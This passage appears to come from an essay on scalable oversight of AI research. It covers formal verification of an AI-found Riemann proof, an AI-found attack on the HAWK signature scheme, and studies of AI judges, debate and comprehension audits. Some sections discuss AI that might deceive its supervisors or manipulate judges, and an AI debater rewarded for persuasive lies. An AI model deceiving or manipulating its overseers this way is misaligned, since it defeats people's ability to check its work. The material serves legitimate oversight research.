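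The formal proof meant that referees no longer had to trust the calculations, but it took eleven years to write, longer than the original proof and the refereeing combined. For most of the history of formal proof, mathematicians rarely used it because it took so long.

### The Riemann hypothesis, checked in a day

AI has greatly reduced that effort. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, with no paper for referees to check.

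The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) They had checked four things:

- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
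- The code compiles. Dozens of people reported that it did, and they got identical output.
- The code proves that statement and not some similar one. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that it matched the theorem in Alpöge's code.
- Each step is valid. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

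Andrew Sutherland of MIT reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that one independent program checked the proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and that the fastest took just over three minutes on 64.

People still had to interpret the results. Older versions of two checkers declined the proof because they didn't support one construction in it, and five of the 175,187 files exceeded another checker's default limit on computing steps. Sutherland had to establish that these were limits of the software rather than faults in the proof. Newer or reconfigured versions then accepted it.

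The communities also had to guard against hostile code. They ran the checkers on an inert export of the proof, so that nothing hidden in the source could interfere. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. Precautions like these would matter for any AI that might try to deceive its supervisors. They work here because a proof checker is a small program with one task.

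### What people still had to read

The statement people had to read is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known ones at the negative even numbers. In Lean it takes one line, though that line relies on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function and everything that definition depends on. Checking 17 million lines took people so little effort because the question was short, famous and written down before anyone had an answer.

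Less famous results don't have that advantage. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, sets out the questions to ask before trusting AI-written Lean code. He notes that in many cases, including the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October, nobody has yet asked them systematically. About 45% of those papers came with some Lean code.

In a passage of the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code and finds that in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. A reviewer who saw only that the code compiled could easily have approved the wrong claim. In these cases, someone has to compare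 the code's statement closely with the paper, which takes longer when the definitions are new.

A month of AI research usually doesn't produce a formal statement that a proof checker could verify. For example, nobody can yet write in one line of Lean that a training method makes a model less likely to deceive its users. A formal proof could cover only part of the work, such as whether a program meets its specification.

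### Knowing that a proof is right and understanding it

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He would not say he knows such a result is true until he had studied it and convinced himself.

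Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 300 words a page, and at the pace people read the science fiction stories in the debate experiments, one person would need two to four working years to read it. Studying it would take longer, because people read mathematics more slowly than fiction.

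On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it passed every check the next day, including a five-hour run in which six checkers accepted it.

Rubinstein is also writing a guide for human readers with the help of several AI models. The second draft is 265 pages long but incomplete. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen numbered assumptions without proving any of them outright, so a reader still has to rely on the Lean code for the hardest part.

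A reviewer who only needs to know that the theorem is true can rely on the certificate, but one who has to decide whether the same method will work on a neighbouring problem, or which project to fund next, needs to understand the ideas. People supervising AI research have to make many such decisions, so certificates would not be enough for them even if every result could have one.

A comparison arose by chance when the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page, human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis on the day of Alpöge's release. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Without those models, specialists might have taken months to find them. The readers didn't need to understand the whole draft, because one real gap is enough to show that a proof is incomplete.

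### A signature scheme that survived two years

Cryptographers rely on the same asymmetry. They can seldom prove that a scheme is secure, so they publish it and invite other experts to break it. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

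Cryptographers measure strength in bits. A key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps to break, and a key with 64 bits takes about 2<sup>64</sup>, which is roughly 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). No one had deployed HAWK yet.

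Two years of review had failed to find the weakness, but the designers acted within a day once someone showed it to them. This supports the central claim of debate, that refuting a false claim can be much easier than judging it unaided. An opponent who knew the attack could have helped a judge decide whether HAWK was secure far more than an extra month could have.

Yet HAWK's reviewers were its opponents throughout those two years, because breaking a candidate earns a cryptographer a reputation. If the best of them had argued against HAWK in a debate in spring 2026, the judge would probably have concluded that the scheme was as strong as its designers believed. The reviewers' failure to find an attack was evidence about their own skill as much as about HAWK's strength. The same is true when an AI debater finds nothing wrong with a month of another AI's research, and nobody can measure how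 good the debater is at finding flaws that everyone else has missed.

### Research that no computer can check

A flaw in an experiment's design is harder to demonstrate than a broken signature scheme. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested whether AI judges can recognise such flaws. They took experiments from well-regarded machine-learning papers, described each as a proposal of about 1,050 words, and had an AI make a second version with one methodological flaw. The two versions typically differed in only 2% of their text. The most common flaw, in about a fifth of the pairs, was to change another factor along with the one being tested, which made it impossible to tell which had affected the result.

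The AI judges had to pick the sounder proposal in each of 1,858 such pairs. Claude Opus 5 picked correctly in both presentation orders for 77.9% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. Ebadian and colleagues then asked the models to score each proposal without seeing the other. Opus 5 gave the sound one the higher score in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model was 4 to 19 points less accurate this way than when it compared the two proposals directly.

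In the debates run by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, the judge chose between two answers and knew that one was right. A month of AI research usually arrives as a single report, with no sound version to compare it with. If human judges lose as much accuracy as the models did without that comparison, the accuracies of 84% and 88% are too optimistic for real reviews. The study that tested the models didn't measure how well unaided people do, so how much accuracy they would lose is unknown.

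The proposals took about five minutes to read, so the judges could read them in full, and extra time made only a limited difference. Every model did better when it reasoned for longer, but the gains shrank. Opus 5 at its lowest setting matched or beat most other models at their best, so on this task the choice of model mattered more than how long it reasoned.

The models often noticed the flaw and then excused it. Some accepted the tampered proposal's stated reason for its design. Others mistook common practice for soundness or extra detail for rigour. On a set of 896 harder pairs, telling the judge that one version contained a flaw improved its accuracy, and telling it what kind of flaw to look for produced the largest further gain. Separate written reviews of the two versions also helped, although they didn't reveal that one had been altered. A critic who points to a possible flaw helps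 the judge in the same way.

Even a perfect critic that pointed to the right paragraph would not settle every case, because people can still disagree about whether the change there is a flaw. Reviewers with graduate training in machine learning checked a sample of the pairs, and saw the original, the altered version and a description of the intended flaw before giving a final verdict. From their verdicts, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. In most of the other pairs they checked, the reviewers agreed that the change altered the method, but not that it clearly made the experiment worse. Some saw it as a reasonable alternative, or thought its importance depended on assumptions the proposal didn't state.

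The researchers think their accuracies are optimistic for real oversight, because the two versions in each pair differ by one isolated flaw, while a real project may have several weaknesses that interact. They also note that some design choices can't be judged on paper, so someone would have to run both versions to find out which was better.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, had people grade how well AI models did tasks drawn from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees on any of these tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, a gap of 17 points, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of automatically scored benchmarks.

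Epoch's graders could see the difference because they do this kind of work and knew what a good result looks like. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be careful about replacing the human graders with AI. The method will stop working when the models are better at the job than Epoch's staff.

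### What made checking cheap or expensive

| Case | How long the work took | How long checking took | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers with planted errors | Perhaps months per paper | About two hours per reviewer | Reviewers found about 30% of the major errors |
| Kepler conjecture, refereed | About six years | Four years, twelve referees | 99% confidence, with the calculations uncertified |
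| Kepler conjecture, formal proof | Eleven more years to write | Computer time | A proof checker |
| Riemann hypothesis | Months, with AI | About a day | Proof checkers and a short, familiar statement |
| HAWK | Two years of review without a successful attack | One day from the published attack to withdrawal | A concrete attack |
| Tampered ML | Published experiments, cut down to short proposals | One reading by an AI judge | The AI's judgement, often wrong |
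| Epoch's tasks | Varied | Grading by hand | Staff who could do the work themselves |

The Riemann proof had far more lines than any referee could read, yet people spent less effort checking it than refereeing the proof of Kepler's conjecture. AI judges, meanwhile, struggled with 1,050-word proposals. Checking took little effort when a computer could test every step against a statement people already understood, or when someone had found a flaw and could demonstrate it. It took a lot of effort when the judge had to search for unknown flaws without help, and the most when trained people could look at the same flaw and disagree about whether it mattered.

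The fixed-time form of scale invariance nearly holds for formal proofs. The human part of the check depends on the length of the statement and hardly at all on how many months went into the proof. The computer's part grows with the proof, but computer time is cheap. The form also holds for a claim that one demonstrable flaw can refute, provided somebody finds the flaw. The theory of recursive debate depends on the same condition.

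Neither condition held for the *BMJ* reviewers, whose position most resembles that of someone approving a month of AI research today. Parts of such research can be made easy to check. A computer can rerun the code to confirm the reported numbers, and a second AI can try to break a safety measure and show the attack if it succeeds. But people would still have to judge whether the experiment supports the report's claim, which is the kind of judgement tested in *Tampered ML*, or find a judge they have good reason to trust.

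## Designing an experiment that supports a longer extrapolation

Computers can't check most of a month's AI research, so people who want to rely on short judging experiments need other evidence that the results carry over to long work. Researchers could get that evidence by lengthening the task in steps and predicting the result of each step before they run it.

### A ladder of gaps

| Rung | Time the judge has | Time a competent person needs | Time ratio | Example |
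|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 6 | A question about a short story |
| Middle | 1 hour | A working day | 8 | Whether a data analysis supports its conclusion |
| Top | A working day | A month | 20 | Whether a project's main finding is sound |

Researchers would measure accuracy on the lower rungs, choose a form of scale invariance, and publish its prediction for the next rung before any judge starts on it. From the bottom rung to the middle one, the task gets 16 times longer while the ratio hardly changes, so this step mostly tests the ratio form. From the middle rung to the top one, both the length and the ratio increase, so either could cause a fall in accuracy. Adding a second group of judges on the top rung, with 20 hours each to keep the ratio at 8, would separate the two effects.

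Suppose judges are right 84% of the time on the bottom rung and 82% on the middle one, with 260 judgments on each. If accuracy falls by the same amount each time the task doubles in length, the prediction for the 20-hour group is about 80%. But sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 69% to 91%. A result could easily fall in a range that wide even if the curve were wrong, so it would only weakly support the curve. Extra judgments on the middle rung narrow the range most, because the extrapolation roughly doubles any error there.

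Once the prediction is precise enough to be proved wrong, a single test of it is more informative than many more results from the bottom rung. Suppose one researcher expects accuracy to hold at 84% on the next rung and another expects it to fall to 74%. Another hundred five-minute judgments can't settle the disagreement, because both researchers expect the same result. But 84 correct judgments out of a hundred on the next rung would be about 18 times as likely if accuracy had held as if it had fallen to 74%.

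Results can reverse when the time limit changes. *K-Bench* (2026) reports that AI agents outscored human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, when both had two hours, but fell behind when both had eight, because people gained more from the extra time. No number of two-hour trials would have revealed this reversal. However, RE-Bench measures how well people and AIs do the work, not how well they judge it.

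Before adding a new rung, researchers can run a check that takes less work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests testing for its two conditions, that the critic outperforms the judge and that the judge checks the critic's claims. Those conditions still need testing on new pairings of models.

A failure would mean something different on each rung. If a method doesn't beat simpler alternatives on the bottom rung, there is nothing to extrapolate. A shortfall on the middle rung suggests that judges couldn't find the decisive evidence in a longer record or couldn't use it, and researchers could check logs of what the judges opened to help tell which. On the top rung, the answer key may be wrong, because experts often disagree about a month's work. A score far above the prediction is also a failure, since it means the researchers chose the wrong curve. Even after a failure,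 people could still use the method for task lengths where its predictions held.

### Knowing the right answer on the higher rungs

Several people can read a short story and agree on the answer to a question about it. But if three experts each did a month-long task to establish the right answer, 260 tasks would take about 125,000 hours, or 60 working years. Experts could score finished work faster than that, but they would then be judges too, and there would be a gap between them and the AI.

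Leaving out the experts also limits what an experiment can show. *K-Bench* graded AI agents on 178 requests from users of a scientific AI service, using a panel of three AI models, two of which were also contestants. No person scored any of the results, so its researchers don't know how the agents compare with human scientists, or whether a scientist would have given the same marks.

Planting flaws takes much less work, because the experimenter knows where they are however long the record is. Judges should also receive unaltered records, so that researchers can measure false alarms. However, people plant the kinds of flaw they can think of, and a capable AI may make others. In a long record, if an experimenter changes a decision from the first week and leaves the rest alone, the later results no longer fit, and a judge may notice the mismatch without understanding the flaw. To avoid this,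 the experimenter has to redo the work that depends on that decision.

For some tasks, the experimenter can score the judge with an automatic check that the judge doesn't see. For example, the judge reads a program, hears the arguments and decides whether the program is correct, and then the experimenter runs tests on it. This works for tasks of any length, as long as someone can write good tests, but real tasks with such tests least need a human judge. Tests can also miss faults, and then a judge who correctly rejects a program is marked wrong.

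Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, propose a method for cases where nobody can write an answer key. They count an answer as right if no rival model can show a judge a specific error in it. Eight models each wrote a question, with an answer, in each of 44 areas of mathematics. A question entered the contest only if its author's answer survived criticism from all the other models. The others then tried to answer it, and the author either accepted each answer or pointed to an error. The two could argue about the alleged error for up to five turns each before a panel of the remaining models voted.

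People decided only the cases on which the panel was not unanimous. They settled 186 claims, including some from preliminary runs, in about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour per claim. The resulting ranking of the models largely agreed with their scores on three mathematics competitions.

Weaker models also seemed able to replace the human adjudicators. GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but it agreed with a much stronger model on 95% of the critiques. However, the panel unanimously upheld more than 90% of the critiques, so a judge who upheld every one would have done nearly as well.

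An answer that nobody refutes can still be wrong. Marro and colleagues compared the unrefuted answers to each question and found that 4.2% of the pairs contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models, but models with the same blind spot could give the same wrong answer. The method also works only where someone can demonstrate an error in a short extract. It is a particularly poor way to produce an answer key for experiments on debate, because it assumes that a rival will find the flaw, which is what those experiments are meant to test.

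Researchers can measure how reliable each of these answer keys is on the bottom rung, where they also know the true answers. On each higher rung, they could then score the judges with two different keys and check whether the measured accuracy is the same.

### Baselines, and the reward for lying

An accuracy of 80% could be excellent or useless, depending on what judges would score without the method. One baseline is the judge working alone with the same time and material. Carro and colleagues measured it by asking each judge for an answer before showing them the debate. They also chose the false statements so that roughly half of the judges would start with a mistaken belief, which let them count both the judges the debate misled and those it corrected.

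Another baseline is deference, in which the judge accepts every answer the AI gives. It is harder to beat than it looks. *Confirmation bias* cites Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), who reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Participants in the first study in *Confirmation bias* also scored lower than they would have by deferring.

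Open consultancy is the most realistic baseline because it resembles how people already use AI. *Confirmation bias* suggests also considering Roger's (2024) stricter version, in which researchers first train the adviser to be convincing. Without this training, the baseline may look safer than it would be in practice.

The scores for simple deference and open consultancy depend on how honest current models are. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, illustrate this with a judge who believes whatever the AI says. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school maths problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be right just as often without providing any oversight.

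They propose measuring the agent score difference, which is how much more an AI gains by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. For each question, they have the AI argue once for the true answer and once for a false one, and record how probable the judge thinks the AI's answer is each time:

agent score difference = log p<sub>true</sub> − log p<sub>false</sub>

If the judge gives a truthful AI a probability of 0.8 and a lying one 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The credulous judge gives both a probability of 1, so the difference is zero, and training on that judge's verdicts would reward an AI equally for lying and for telling the truth.

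Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their version of the score was twice the gap between the two probabilities, so its maximum was 2. Debate scored about 1.4, the judge alone 1.24, and consultancy about 0.3. An adviser who made one argument without questioning scored 1.23, so they suggest that answering the judge's questions gave the adviser a chance to manipulate the judge.

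The measure assumes that models lie as well when instructed to as they would on their own. It is also an average, and a single successful lie could do more harm than many small failures, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases too. The measure can also be expensive to run on the higher rungs. A debate in which both sides speak at the same time gives both probabilities in one run, but the other methods need two runs per question with different judges.

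### What a long experiment costs

To plan an experiment, researchers need to know how many judgments it takes to notice a fall in accuracy. Suppose they want to detect a fall from 84% to 74%, the two accuracies Michael and colleagues measured after debates and consultancies. The usual standard is 80% power, which means that if the fall is real, the experiment has an 80% chance of giving a statistically significant result. The number of judgments needed in each arm (one group of judges working under the same conditions) is approximately

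n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. This gives 7.85 × (0.134 + 0.192) / 0.01, or about 260. The next table shows what 260 judgments cost at different lengths, using the $17.50 per 20 minutes that *Confirmation bias* paid its freelancers.

| Time per judgment | Hours per arm | Hours for two arms | Pay for two arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 22 | 43 | $2,300 |
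| 1 hour | 260 | 520 | $27,000 |
| A working day | 2,080 | 4,160 | $218,000 |
| 20 hours | 5,200 | 10,400 | $546,000 |

An arm that takes one person about half a week with five-minute judgments takes a full working year with day-long ones, which is a strong reason why studies stay short. The table also leaves out the cost of producing 260 long pieces of work and finding out which are right. Specialists would also charge more than these freelancers did.

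Even the short studies are often too small. Michael and colleagues had 154 debates and 96 consultancies, which by the same formula gave them slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting a real ten-point difference. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 were right 70% of the time after a debate and 60% after a consultancy. Detecting that difference takes about 350 judgments per arm, more than the same difference would take at higher accuracy, because results vary more when accuracy is closer to 50%. Detecting a five-point drop from 84% takes about 940.

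### Cheaper designs

Researchers can save money on the top rung by looking only for large failures. Detecting a fall from 84% to 64% takes about 72 judgments per arm, or 576 hours per arm if each judgment takes an eight-hour working day. They would probably miss a smaller fall, and should say so when they publish the prediction.

Having each judge make many judgments spreads out the cost of training them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants each reviewed 12 court cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Only some of them had an AI assistant's recommendations. Court staff usually take about four minutes per case, but the participants were inexperienced. When time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, which made slow reviewers look lenient. Any experiment with a time limit needs a rule for unfinished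 judgments, and that rule can affect the result.

Twelve judgments from one person give less information than one judgment from each of twelve people. If each judge makes twelve judgments, all under one condition, and a tenth of the variation in accuracy comes from differences between judges, each condition needs 2.1 times as many judgments, or about 550 instead of 260. A repeated-measures design, in which every judge works under both conditions, avoids most of this increase because a good judge raises the score of both.

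But what judges learn on one case can affect how they judge the next. Carro and colleagues avoided this by showing each person a single debate, and Michael and colleagues let each participant judge only one question per story. On the top rung, a judge following the one-question rule would spend a day getting to know a project and then answer one question about it.

Repeated judgments can be expensive too. In the second study in *Confirmation bias*, the 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, and each question took 20 minutes. That comes to roughly 1,700 hours of work and $89,000 at the basic rate. The researchers chose a sample of 106 to have a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about eight points.

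Researchers can also use fewer, longer cases and learn more from each one. Suppose they plant ten flaws in each month-long record and count how many the judge finds in a day. Allowing for careful judges, who tend to find several flaws, and careless ones, who tend to find few, about 50 records would give as much information as 260 separate judgments and take 400 hours per arm instead of 2,080. But a record with ten flaws is unlike most real work, and a judge who finds one flaw may start distrusting everything else. Varying the number of flaws from zero upwards would reduce this problem.

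AI judges could cover the remaining rungs of the ladder cheaply, but people and AI models responded very differently to the same debates in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. So researchers would need human judgments on at least two rungs to check the shape of the AI judges' curve.

### Auditing whether people still understand the work

Much real research has no answer key of any kind. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) proposes testing whether the people responsible for a piece of AI-written research understand it. The proposal responds to signs that people are reviewing AI-written work less closely. In a sample of open-source AI projects, human reviewers in the second quarter of 2026 wrote about 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted code as reviewers wrote on code in early 2024.

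Independent auditors choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. They study it, then question the team responsible for up to about ninety minutes, in a meeting similar to a thesis defence. The team gets too little notice to catch up on work it hasn't understood, and can't use AI to answer. Together, its members must explain the design, the code and the process in depth and show a good grasp of the findings. They don't have to explain why the AI model behaves as it does, because researchers in the field don't know either.

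If the team fails, the company pauses the release of anything that depends on the contribution until the team shows that it understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release systems. To detect a widespread loss of understanding, the auditors sample contributions at random. If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance that n audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. If 10% would fail, 22 audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one.

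No company has tried this yet. The proposed pilot would run 22 audits over three months and take about 1,000 hours in total from two auditors, plus 150 from the company's staff. Each auditor would spend about 23 hours per contribution. For a month's work, the time ratio would be about 7, close to the ratio in the five-minute reading experiments. The auditors would grade each audit separately, and the pilot would succeed only if they agreed at least 90% of the time.

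A pass wouldn't show that the research is right. The grading rules explicitly treat errors of scientific judgement separately, so a team could pass by fluently explaining a flawed experiment. The proposal also acknowledges that if a pilot found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood everything or the auditors had missed gaps. Planting flaws in some of the contributions would help with both problems. Researchers could then see whether the teams that pass are also better at catching errors, which would make the audits useful evidence on the top rung.

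### What a paper should report

Before anyone applies a result to a larger gap, the paper should give:

- the time judges actually used, as well as the limit, and how long competent people took to do the task unaided;
- how much of the material the judges saw, and how they compared with experts when they had no time pressure;
- how the researchers knew the right answers, and how often independent experts agreed with them;
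- the accuracy of the judge alone, of simple deference and of open consultancy on the same questions;
- accuracy on the questions the AI got right and on those it got wrong, as separate figures;
- whether anyone had trained the AI to persuade judges, and the agent score difference;
- how many people judged, how many judgments each of them made, and whom the researchers left out and why;
- how often judges opened the decisive evidence and checked it against the claim;
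- the form of scale invariance the researchers rely on, and which of its other assumptions they tested;
- the predictions they published before moving to a larger gap, with ranges, and the results;
- the longest task on which a prediction held, and the smallest fall in accuracy that the experiment could have detected there.
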